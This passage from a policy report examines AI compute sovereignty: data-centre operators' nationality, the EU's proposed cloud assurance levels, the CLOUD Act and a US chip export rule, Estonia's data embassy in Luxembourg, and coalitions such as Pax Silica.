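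They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it had only lent money or supplied hardware. They began with a list of well-known cloud companies, assumed that each was the operator wherever it appeared, and then reviewed every case. Since few projects publish their number of chips, they used investment value as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

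American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 per cent of the total value, most of it in China, and domestic companies in other countries operated projects worth 11 per cent. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 per cent, so the American share of the total could be anywhere between 48 and 84 per cent. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 per cent of the value.

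They don't rank countries, but they do estimate how far the American position changes when operators count as well as location. About 54 per cent of the world's large-scale data centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent, then the share within reach of the US government is

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

The United States was already first by location, with 54 per cent, and its share rises to about 76 per cent. This is a rough estimate because the 54 per cent covers data centres of all kinds, and the calculation treats China's capacity like other countries', although public information on Chinese projects is scarce and American companies are less likely to run them.

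The change is greater for smaller countries. In 26 of them, American companies were the only identified operators, by value. All of that computing would count as American in a ranking by operator. Chinese companies were the only identified operators in eight countries, and five had both.

In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. But every AI project in the dataset that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. A country can therefore host the machines under a domestic operator and still need US government permission to import more.

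### Why almost no country can control every layer

Full control would require a country to have every layer of AI production at home. Tanner and colleagues at Brookings found choke points in minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models and applications, and in the skilled people and governance that every layer needs. They concluded that full control is infeasible for almost any country. The chip supply chain supports this conclusion, since even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for parts of it.

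Brookings recommends "managed interdependence". A government would list its dependencies layer by layer, deal with those it has the resources to address, spread the rest across several suppliers and allies, and insist on technical standards that let it switch suppliers. This is sensible where there are several suppliers, but it does nothing about ASML's lithography machines, which have no competitor. Dividing a ministry's work among Amazon, Google and Microsoft also helps little if the fear is an order from the US government, because all three would have to obey it.

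Independence also takes time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the technological frontier. For example, a hospital that waits ten years for a domestic model has no model to use in the meantime.

Companies now sell governments products that appear to offer a way out of this choice. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these products give buyers more domestic control over computing infrastructure, data handling and local versions of models. But they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies without ending it.

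CIO Dive describes two of the survey's examples. A government that builds on Nvidia's offering relies less on a foreign cloud company but more on one chip vendor, and may find it costly to move to AMD or Intel later. OpenAI's programme may improve local access to its best models, but it gives the buyer no further control over the underlying systems. For a health ministry, such a product might settle where patients' records are stored without settling who can change or stop the model that reads them.

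According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many countries are no longer satisfied with a local data centre and now insist on full operational control and, in some cases, majority local ownership.

### The European Union's four tiers

The EU is trying to put these distinctions into law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and tell public bodies which ones they may buy. The Commission is worried because EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies have over 70 per cent.

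The table takes its rules on proof from the proposal and its summaries of the criteria from two Mondaq legal notes, *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* and *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. The shares are the Commission's expectations, most of them reported in *Cloud*, an article in Germany's digital-magazin.de.

| Level | Main demands on the provider | Proof | Expected share of public-sector data or services |
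|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Self-assessment | 70% |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too; safeguards against foreign access to data and foreign shutdown | Independent audit | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control; staff with EU citizenship | Independent audit | 9% |
| 4 | Full transparency and control over the software supply chain; no interference from a non-EU country | Independent audit | 1% |

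Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 1 is mainly about location, level 2 about operational control and level 3 about the operator's nationality. Machines anywhere in the European Union meet the location requirement, so an Estonian ministry that rents machines in Ireland would satisfy level 1, although the Oxford group would count those machines as Irish.

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Each member state would also have to identify public work that helps preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for it. The Commission could overrule the choice. A body whose cloud service didn't meet the required level would have up to twelve months to move. Bodies could claim an exception if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender had failed within the past year, or if compliance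 would be disproportionately expensive. Ministries may claim these exceptions often, since EU companies have such a small market share.

Companies from outside the EU could reach level 3 if the Commission approved their home country. The conditions resemble the four abilities in the health ministry example. The country must have no measures that would let it get at data in conflict with EU rules, none that could force a provider to degrade or disrupt its service, and none that impede the supply of up-to-date technology. (It must also keep its own cloud market and public tenders open to European companies.)

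The United States looks like a poor candidate, since it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for foreigners nine days after the Commission published the proposal. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that American law on access to data makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for US companies. But *Cloud* cites a report by the German site netzpolitik.org that the draft could still let them qualify.

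None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree, and the target for adoption is late 2027. The two members of parliament who lead on the act presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, which is not yet Parliament's position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The two members fear "label shopping", with some reason. Under the Commission's text, a provider applies for recognition in the country where it has its head office, which could tempt it to settle where the authority is lenient. However, other countries can object, and the Commission can settle the dispute.

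The European Parliament rapporteurs' draft would replace much of the governments' discretion with a fixed list, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Tax records, social security and critical health information would need level 3, while classified information and defence would need level 4. The draft would also cover critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy, accept EU residents as well as citizens as staff, and cut the time allowed for the move to six months. The Council's draft would instead exclude defence and national security from the act entirely.

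TechUK has an interest in the outcome because the British technology companies it represents could lose contracts at levels 3 and 4, but its main objection is still serious. It expects the stricter rules to create far more demand for EU-based services than the EU can meet, leaving public bodies with more control over worse technology.

### Country A on every measure

In the example of A's health ministry, the model's owner is in B, the data centre is in C, the operator's headquarters are in D, and E licenses the chips. Suppose A belongs to the EU, the other four do not, and the chVendor is from E. The table scores this arrangement and three alternatives. In the last alternative, the model's weights are public, and the ministry runs its own copy on rented machines in two countries outside the EU, with two unrelated operators from different countries.

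| Measure | Original arrangement | Data centre moves to A | Operator from A takes over as well | Own copy of the model with two foreign hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on A's territory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator from A | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chip vendor from A | No | No | No | No |
| A's courts can enforce orders at the data centre | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One foreign government can stop the service tonight | Yes: B, C or D | Yes: B or D | Yes: B | No |
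| Foreign companies can read the records | Yes | Yes | Yes, the model's owner | Yes, both operators |
| Highest EU level for the cloud | None | 1, or 2 with safeguards | 3, perhaps 4 | None |

Moving the data centre to A improves A's place in a census and gives its courts something to enforce orders against. C's government can then no longer stop the service, but B and D still can.

If the operator is also domestic, A meets the Oxford group's test of a domestic data centre and a domestic company. Its cloud could also qualify for the level that the Parliament's draft requires for critical health information. But the owner in B still runs the model, so an order from B's government could end the service in an evening, as the American order did with Claude Fable 5. The EU audit might miss this risk if the model is not part of the cloud service that the auditors examine.

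The ministry with two foreign hosts fails every Oxford test and would need an exception under the EU act to buy the service. But it is the only one of the four that could lose any single supplier and still answer doctors' questions the next morning, provided it has practised the switch. Its weakness is confidentiality, because two foreign operators can usually read the records.

A ministry that cares about both secrecy and continuity could run its own copy of the model at home with a domestic operator. Only the chip vendor's row would still count against it, and E could withhold replacements but not stop the machines already in place. A would have to find electricity, engineers and a published model good enough for its doctors. It would also want a second site, since having two foreign hosts at least protected it against a fire at one of them.

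## Whose law applies to a data centre abroad

A backup in another country protects a ministry against disasters at home, but it puts the ministry's records within reach of that country's law. Several countries' laws often apply at once, since international law allows more than one state to claim authority over the same machine and has no general rule for deciding whose claim takes priority.

### Four grounds for a claim

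Territory is the oldest basis for a state's legal authority. A state may make rules for whatever is within its borders, so a host country can apply its planning, privacy and criminal law to every server there. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, reports in *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) that states once relied mostly on territory, with exceptions for nationals who travelled. They now claim authority abroad much more often, partly because people move around more and there are more multinational companies.

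A state may also regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, although governments often look at its headquarters or its ultimate owner instead. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. American courts applied it to foreign price-fixing cartels, despite other governments' protests. The protective principle covers conduct abroad that threatens the state itself, such as forging its currency. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) discusses this principle along with two rarer ones, one for crimes against a state's nationals abroad and one for crimes, such as piracy, that any state may punish.

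All five countries in the health ministry example could claim jurisdiction. C has the building on its territory. B can regulate the model's owner and D can regulate the operator, because each is that country's own company. A can cite the harm to its patients if the service fails, and E can argue that its security is at risk if the data centre also serves its enemies. These claims can all be lawful at once, but A would struggle to enforce its claim unless one of the companies does business there.

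### The CLOUD Act and the operator's nationality

In 2013 American investigators wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not automatically extend to data overseas. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by the government's lawyers Wall, Blanco and colleagues, asked the Supreme Court whether an American email provider must disclose messages that it controls but has chosen to store abroad. The Court never ruled on the question; Congress passed the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in 2018 while the case was pending, according to Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty*.

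The act's central provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Moving a ministry's records from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore does not protect them from the act if the same company runs both sites. Encrypting the records gives some protection if only the ministry holds the key, because the provider then cannot hand over readable data. The act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a European company with enough American business.

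Under the act, American officials need a warrant or other legal process to obtain data from servers in Europe, and European law may forbid the disclosure. The EU's privacy regulation addresses demands from foreign courts, and its Data Act requires providers to guard non-personal data against foreign government access that conflicts with EU law. A company may therefore have to break either American or EU law when one requires a disclosure that the other prohibits.

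It isn't clear how often this happens to governments. Microsoft received 27,412 requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. It rejected 20 per cent of them and handed over the content of consumer accounts in 5 per cent. These figures are poor evidence of the risk to a ministry, because its records would be more likely to interest an intelligence service than law enforcement.

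The Dutch government decided not to wait for a case. It blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that supports DigiD, the system that residents use to log in to tax, pension and health services. According to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*, there is no public evidence that American authorities had sought DigiD data. The machines would have stayed where they were. The sale would only have changed the nationality of the owner, and that was enough for the government to confirm its ban on 13 October 2026 after a review. (Proceedings over the purchase continue.)

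On 23 November US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act and to raise the matter with their hosts by 19 December. He singled out the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, with its four assurance levels, as in effect shutting American companies out of sensitive work. The European Commission rejected that description.

### The chip rule and the protection of the state

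The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further than the CLOUD Act, because it can apply when the data centre, its operator and its customer are all foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wants to stop companies from getting by remote rental what they may not import. It set out this aim in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official name for AI.)

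The rule works through the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is

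12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758.

Capacity at several sites counts together if the operator runs them as one pool. The threshold is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that a company could have exported more than twice as much without a licence under the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took practical effect.

Export controls normally apply when goods move. To cover chips already abroad, BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer". Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 H100s to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The operator needs a US licence for the change, even though the chips haven't moved. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that chips installed before the rule can need a new authorisation.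 In the ministry example, E could make it an offence to run existing chips for a prohibited customer. The US government has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule's legal basis in international law is debatable. BIS's stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to threaten US national security. BIS is thus appealing to the protective principle, but a state could describe almost any trade with a rival as a threat, so the principle needs some limit. BIS also relies on the technology's American origin, as if jurisdiction followed the hardware. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment based on American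 technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality.

The rule's legality is also in doubt under American law. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It later supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. A court might eventually strike down some of it, but an operator waiting for chips has good reason to comply in the meantime.

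The rule may also make host countries more dependent on American operators. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the supplier files monthly reports. A Singaporean data centre company will therefore find it harder to buy chips than Amazon will in the same city, and a ministry that switches to Amazon comes under the CLOUD Act. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore first responded that it was studying the details. Malaysia is using its own territorial power and will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

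### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

States can reduce such conflicts by agreeing in advance which of them will give up its claims. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted a copy of its essential registers abroad. It tried a Microsoft cloud in 2014 but found that this gave it too little control, according to Euronews (2019). Luxembourg could offer highly fault-tolerant, state-owned data centres, which Estonia lacked, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. The two prime ministers signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023), and Estonia's parliament did too.

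The new agreement's preamble calls the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations "not sufficient" for hosting data. The convention protects the premises of a diplomatic mission, such as an embassy, and a leased server room with no diplomats is not obviously a mission. The agreement therefore copies many of the convention's protections and applies them to machines.

Article 3 makes the room inviolable. Luxembourg's police, judges, soldiers and civil servants may not enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, and nobody may search the room or seize it to satisfy a debt. In a fire or similar emergency, Article 3 presumes Estonia's approval. The Vienna Convention gives embassies almost the same protection, but it has no such exception. The presumption is sensible because the room is full of hot electronics and nobody from Estonia is on duty there, but it also lets the host enter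 if someone exaggerates an emergency.

Under Article 5, the equipment and software licences that Estonia installs are Estonian assets and immune from every form of legal process. Article 6 classes everything stored on the machines as state archives, which are inviolable. The Vienna Convention also protects a mission's archives wherever they are, but its drafters were thinking of paper documents. Estonia may encrypt its official communications freely, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. If a disaster interrupts communications, the room gets the same priority as an embassy.

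Luxembourg must also provide the room in full working order, let Estonia's representative in, and protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. A state hosting an embassy must take all appropriate steps against intrusion, which is a more demanding duty if the state protects its own buildings poorly. Estonia may not use the room for purposes incompatible with the agreement or with international law. The agreement provides for no inspections, so Luxembourg would have to trust Estonia to comply.

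No clause in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg transfers territory, and Article 8 places the agreement under international and EU law, supplemented by the law of Luxembourg. The text therefore doesn't support the Estonian official who told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Embassies also remain the host state's territory, despite the popular belief that they are foreign soil. Estonia can make rules for its own registers and officials anywhere, and Luxembourg has promised not to use its police and courts to interfere, which matters more than a transfer of territory to a state that mainly wants to keep its host out.

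Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which gives Estonia time to move the archives. Luxembourg may then hand them only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must protect the archives as it would its own until a "legal representative" of Estonia appears. This clause seems to anticipate an occupation. An occupier might send its own representative to collect the population register, and whether Luxembourg handed it over would depend on whether it recognised that representative's government.

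### What other countries have enacted or offered

Monaco has had a similar arrangement in Luxembourg since July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Most newer proposals come from the Gulf, and fewer are in force than the publicity suggests.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes a law Bahrain has enacted that lets foreign states' laws apply to designated cloud environments, with approval case by case. This takes less time than negotiating a treaty with each guest state. But a legislature can normally repeal its own statute, while Luxembourg has to give Estonia two years' notice to end their agreement.

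Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law, still a draft in May 2026, would create three kinds of hub. A private hub would be a separate site operating only under the guest country's law. An extended hub would let an operator or its users host work under the guest's law. A virtual hub would be a shared environment in which foreign work fell under a foreign state's jurisdiction, so two customers in the same building might answer to different courts. Some hubs would need a treaty with the guest government, and others only a regulator's approval. In some versions Saudi courts could assist foreign ones, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

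G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, wants governments to use its data centres and software as digital embassies. It presents them as protection against disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries with expensive land and energy. Semafor reported this in January 2026 as a sales pitch, not a signed agreement. A contract with G42 would not bind the government of the United Arab Emirates, whose police can enter the building, so the guest country would also need a promise from that government. Under the November rule, advanced chips going to the Emirates need a US licence unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval.

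The World Economic Forum, working with the consultancy Bain & Company, has tried to set common expectations for such deals through a framework with five dimensions of trust. The first is political commitment, which must outlast a change of government. The second is the legal basis, which should settle immunities, disputes, access and commercial use. The third is data management, under which the parties should classify the data, log every request from the host or a third party, and set up independent oversight, perhaps through a joint commission. The fourth is technical safeguards, including isolation from other customers, strong encryption and the ability to move elsewhere. The fifth is operational rules, which cover audits, practice in switching to another site, and protection for the guest if the host suddenly wants more of the computing capacity for itself.

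The framework is voluntary and is meant to support treaties, not replace them, but it is still a useful checklist. By its standard, the Estonian agreement covers the law well but barely addresses operations. It does not provide for audits, rehearsals or a joint commission, although the two authorities may have arranged these separately. It also does not guarantee computing capacity, which hardly mattered for a backup of registers but would matter a great deal for AI.

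### A court order, a foreign order and an attack

If a Luxembourg court ordered disclosure of the records Estonia stores there, Estonia's immunities would bar the government from lawfully enforcing the order. If officers took the disks anyway, Estonia could go to arbitration, but each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and the records would be copied long before the tribunal met. Encryption would protect the records sooner, because the officers couldn't read the disks if Estonia held the only keys.

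This protection is weaker for AI than for a backup, because a stored register can stay encrypted for years, but records normally have to be decrypted before a model can process them. A ministry could keep only encrypted copies of its most sensitive registers abroad and run the model on those registers at home.

An order from the operator's home state is harder to deal with, because a host can give up only its own claims. If Bahrain promises a guest that Bahraini law won't apply to its records, the US CLOUD Act still applies to any that Amazon stores. Luxembourg avoided most of this problem by hosting Estonia's data in a state-owned data centre. But if an American company supplied Estonia's software, it would not have to renew the licences just because they were immune from legal process. A legal solution would require the operator's home state to join the agreement and promise not to use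 its power over the company.

The home state may want to stop the service rather than read the records. David Newman, an American lawyer who appeared with a Microsoft executive before journalists in Dublin, said that US law has no standing "kill switch" for technology abroad. That may describe the statutes correctly, but the Commerce Department used its existing powers to take Claude Fable 5 offline in one evening. Sanctions are another way to stop a service. Microsoft reportedly blocked the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denies this, and the court has since moved to a European alternative.

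Operators are now selling technical answers to fears of both secret access and a cut-off. In October 2026 Microsoft announced that European partners would oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems. It also said customers could run some of its AI and developer software on their own hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). Oversight makes secret access harder, but Microsoft, as an American company, still has legal duties under American law. Offline software gives stronger protection against a cut-off, although Microsoft could still withhold updates.

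Neither encryption nor immunity from the host's police protects a data centre from physical attack by a third party. In March 2026, Amazon facilities in Bahrain, which has the host law, and the United Arab Emirates, home to G42, came under attack. A government that kept its main system in one country and its backup in the other would have had both at risk in the same month. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, but a data centre that also serves an army can become a lawful target, and customers of a shared cloud seldom know who else is using it.

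A second site helps if it is far enough away and ready to take over. Backing up records this way is cheap. In 2019 Estonia was paying Luxembourg €200,000 to €300,000 a year, enough to buy six to ten H100 chips at their release price. A ministry that wants its AI service to survive an attack has to pay for accelerators that may sit idle, and it needs a model it can run at the second site. If the model's weights haven't been published, the ministry also needs the owner's permission, which the owner's government could forbid.

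| Event | Law | Encryption | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's court or police seek the records | Strong under a treaty; less secure under a statute | Protects stored records if only the guest has the keys | No help |
| Operator's home state orders disclosure | Helps only if that state has agreed to hold back | Protects stored records if only the guest has the keys | No help |
| Operator's home state orders a cut-off | Helps only if that state has agreed to hold back | No help | Works with an unrelated operator and a model the guest can run itself |
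| Attack on the building | Obliges the host to protect the site, but does not stop the attacker | Keeps any stolen disks unreadable | Works if it is distant, equipped and rehearsed |

A second site can also make records harder to keep secret, because each new host or operator may give another state a claim to them. A government could reasonably store copies of its tax records in three countries to guard against loss, but keep the names of its spies in only one to limit the risk of disclosure.

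## What governments can do without a common authority

A government that stores copies of its tax records in three countries relies on those countries to keep their promises and on its suppliers to continue serving all three sites. It can get such promises by contract, by joining a coalition of friendly states, or by negotiating in a diplomatic forum. Supporters of a common authority think these methods are too weak and want states to give an international organisation its own powers over compute.

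### The argument for a common body

The argument has three premises:

1. Computing that crosses borders creates problems that no state can solve alone.
2. Contracts and informal cooperation fail to solve those problems.
3. A body with its own powers would do better.

If all three premises are true of the same problem, states have a reason to set up a body to deal with it. The requirement that it be the same problem is easy to miss, because "problems" covers at least four things here, and a premise can be true of one and false of another.

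Insecure supply is the risk that a foreign government or company will stop a service a state relies on, or refuse to sell it more chips. Unequal access is the lack of compute in countries that can't pay for it or have nothing to offer in exchange. Conflicting rules arise when two states give one operator incompatible orders, as can happen under American and European laws on disclosing data. Dangerous use includes renting accelerators to plan cyberattacks and training a model that its developer can't control.

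Premise 1 is true of insecure supply for almost every country, since even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. It isn't strictly true of unequal access, because one rich government could pay for data centres in many poor countries. For unequal access, the premise has to be that no government will pay enough, perhaps because each would rather the others paid. Conflicting rules usually take two states to resolve, but two may be enough. Estonia and Luxembourg resolved a conflict over one server room by signing a treaty, without creating a new organisation.

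Dangerous use fits premise 1 best. Suppose that ten countries can each earn 3 by letting developers train risky models on their territory, and that each country that does so causes an expected harm of 1 to every one of the ten, itself included. Whatever the others do, a country gains 3 − 1 = 2 by letting the developers in, but if all ten do so, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. These numbers are invented, and if the harm were 4 instead of 1, every country would turn the developers away for its own sake. Anyone who relies on premise 1 therefore has to show that the host doesn't bear most of the harm itself. An agreement may also need only a few countries. About four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and China, so an agreement between those two would cover most of it.

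Premise 3 needs its own evidence, because the failure of contracts doesn't show that an organisation would succeed. Cihon and colleagues, cited in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), concluded that leaving AI governance to many separate forums has costs but also benefits, since competing forums can experiment and adapt.

### Contracts and the price of distrust

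*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to test whether a country with cheap electricity could get compute through trade. The country would build data centres, rent most of the capacity to richer countries, and use the income and the remaining capacity for its own needs.

Lokshin starts with the cost of producing compute in each country, after correcting for energy subsidies that make some countries look cheaper than they are. He then adds the costs of selling it abroad. Network delay reduces the value of the compute to the buyer. Distrust adds a surcharge, which he calls a sovereignty premium, and its size depends on the pair of countries. A German bank, for instance, might want a much bigger discount from a data centre in Kyrgyzstan than from one in Finland.

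Hardware accounts for about 90 per cent of the cost of producing compute, and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Even modest distrust of a foreign provider can therefore outweigh its cost advantage. Suppose one country can produce an hour of an accelerator's time for $2.00 and another for $2.30. If buyers distrust the cheaper country's service enough to treat it as though it cost 20 per cent more, they will compare $2.40 with $2.30 and choose the second country.

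When Lokshin added such premiums to the model, low-cost developing countries lost nearly all their potential exports to rich OECD democracies. Borrowing costs added to their disadvantage. Paying 10 percentage points more for capital than the big cloud companies do raises an operator's costs by about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the entire difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

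Investment so far fits this picture. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer of the 85, has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most among developing countries, although they are only in the middle of the cost ranking. (India and Brazil also have large home markets, which may explain part of their success.)

Lokshin concludes that these countries lack institutional credibility: enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, power contracts that investors trust, access to finance, and political alignment with the buyers. They control some of this themselves. Kyrgyzstan can pass a data protection law and leave it unchanged for ten years on its own, but it can't decide how foreign buyers see its political alignment.

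The model gives premise 2 some support, because these contracts fail when the buyer doubts that the host will honour them. An outside guarantor could help if buyers trusted it more than they trusted the host. The guarantor wouldn't have to be a new body with powers over compute, since development banks already guarantee some investments against political risk.

Trade also does little for the poorest buyers. If hardware costs the same everywhere, an hour on an accelerator costs about as much in Togo as in Britain, but it takes a far larger share of a Togolese ministry's budget than of a British one's.

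### What Pax Silica's members have promised

The United States has tried to secure its AI supply chain through a coalition it calls Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 at a summit in Washington with eight other countries, all of which signed a declaration except the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the signatories agreed to keep supplies to the AI industry stable, respond together to unfair practices such as dumping, and cooperate on software, data infrastructure, chips and mineral refining.

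ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted seven signatories to the coalition at its launch and 25 by August, by which time 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The Emirates, the Netherlands, India, Germany and the EU had joined the coalition by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). One of the coalition's practical projects, Pax Pass, would give members that ship AI goods through Panama faster, pre-approved customs processing.

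Members also get "concierge" help buying American AI products. However, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that members' own companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that assemble American AI export packages. This treats members more as customers than as co-owners.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In the text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, the governments define two things they will protect. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer could, for example, give "hostile actors" a military advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy systems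 and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The governments call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and security.

A government would find it hard to break this declaration, which doesn't contain the word "shall" that treaties usually use to impose duties. The signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each keeps its own rules. None of them promises to sell chips to anyone else, and the declaration doesn't provide for a court, a vote, a budget or a permanent staff. The original declaration of December 2025 was non-binding too, according to the encyclopaedia article *Pax Silica*. The ten signatories don't include the Netherlands or Taiwan, both of which are essential to making advanced chips.

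Events on two days in 2026 show how little the coalition protects members that fear being cut off. On 25 June, governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, told them they should not approach AI primarily through restriction. No customer in any of their countries could use Claude Fable 5 that day, because the American suspension order of 12 June made no exception for allies. On 15 November, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department released its new chip rule the same day. That rule makes advanced chips harder for Singapore's own operators to buy. A member could argue that either measure went against the spirit of the 2025 pledge of stable supplies, but no court could hear its complaint.

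Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, described the aim of the San Francisco Declaration as "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that a country protects its technological independence through deep alliances (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). Israel has gained partners who agree with it about what needs protecting, but no assurance against the partner that controls most of the supply.

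A weak text can still be useful. The United States coordinated its export controls with Japan and the Netherlands without any common authority, and the controls still restrict China's chipmakers. But they deny technology to an outsider, which allies agree on more easily than limits on what they may do to each other. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to the Pax Silica declaration, saying countries should not be "forming exclusive groupings". Some commentators in India had also described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

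### A compute coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply-chain strengths, because no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They argue that the countries that host this infrastructure will influence who controls AI and how people use it. If authoritarian governments led in AI, they could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Catastrophic accidents would also become more likely, because these governments tend to hide failures.

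The partners would start with very different amounts of computing power. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentrations of AI chips in operation.

The same paper's financial model weakens the case that these countries need a coalition to catch up, because its results depend heavily on delays. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second in the ranking of ten countries, and if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth. National governments mostly control these delays themselves. For example, a coalition can lend Germany money and engineers to build a substation, but German authorities still have to approve it.

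Limiting membership to democracies also has a drawback, because it would exclude the United Arab Emirates, which shares the top of the ranking with the United States and which Pax Silica was willing to admit. The restriction alone would not make the remaining members secure, because about three-quarters of high-performance AI compute is in the United States. The other members would still depend on the US government's decisions unless the coalition's rules limited what it could decide.

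### Blocs and the companies inside them

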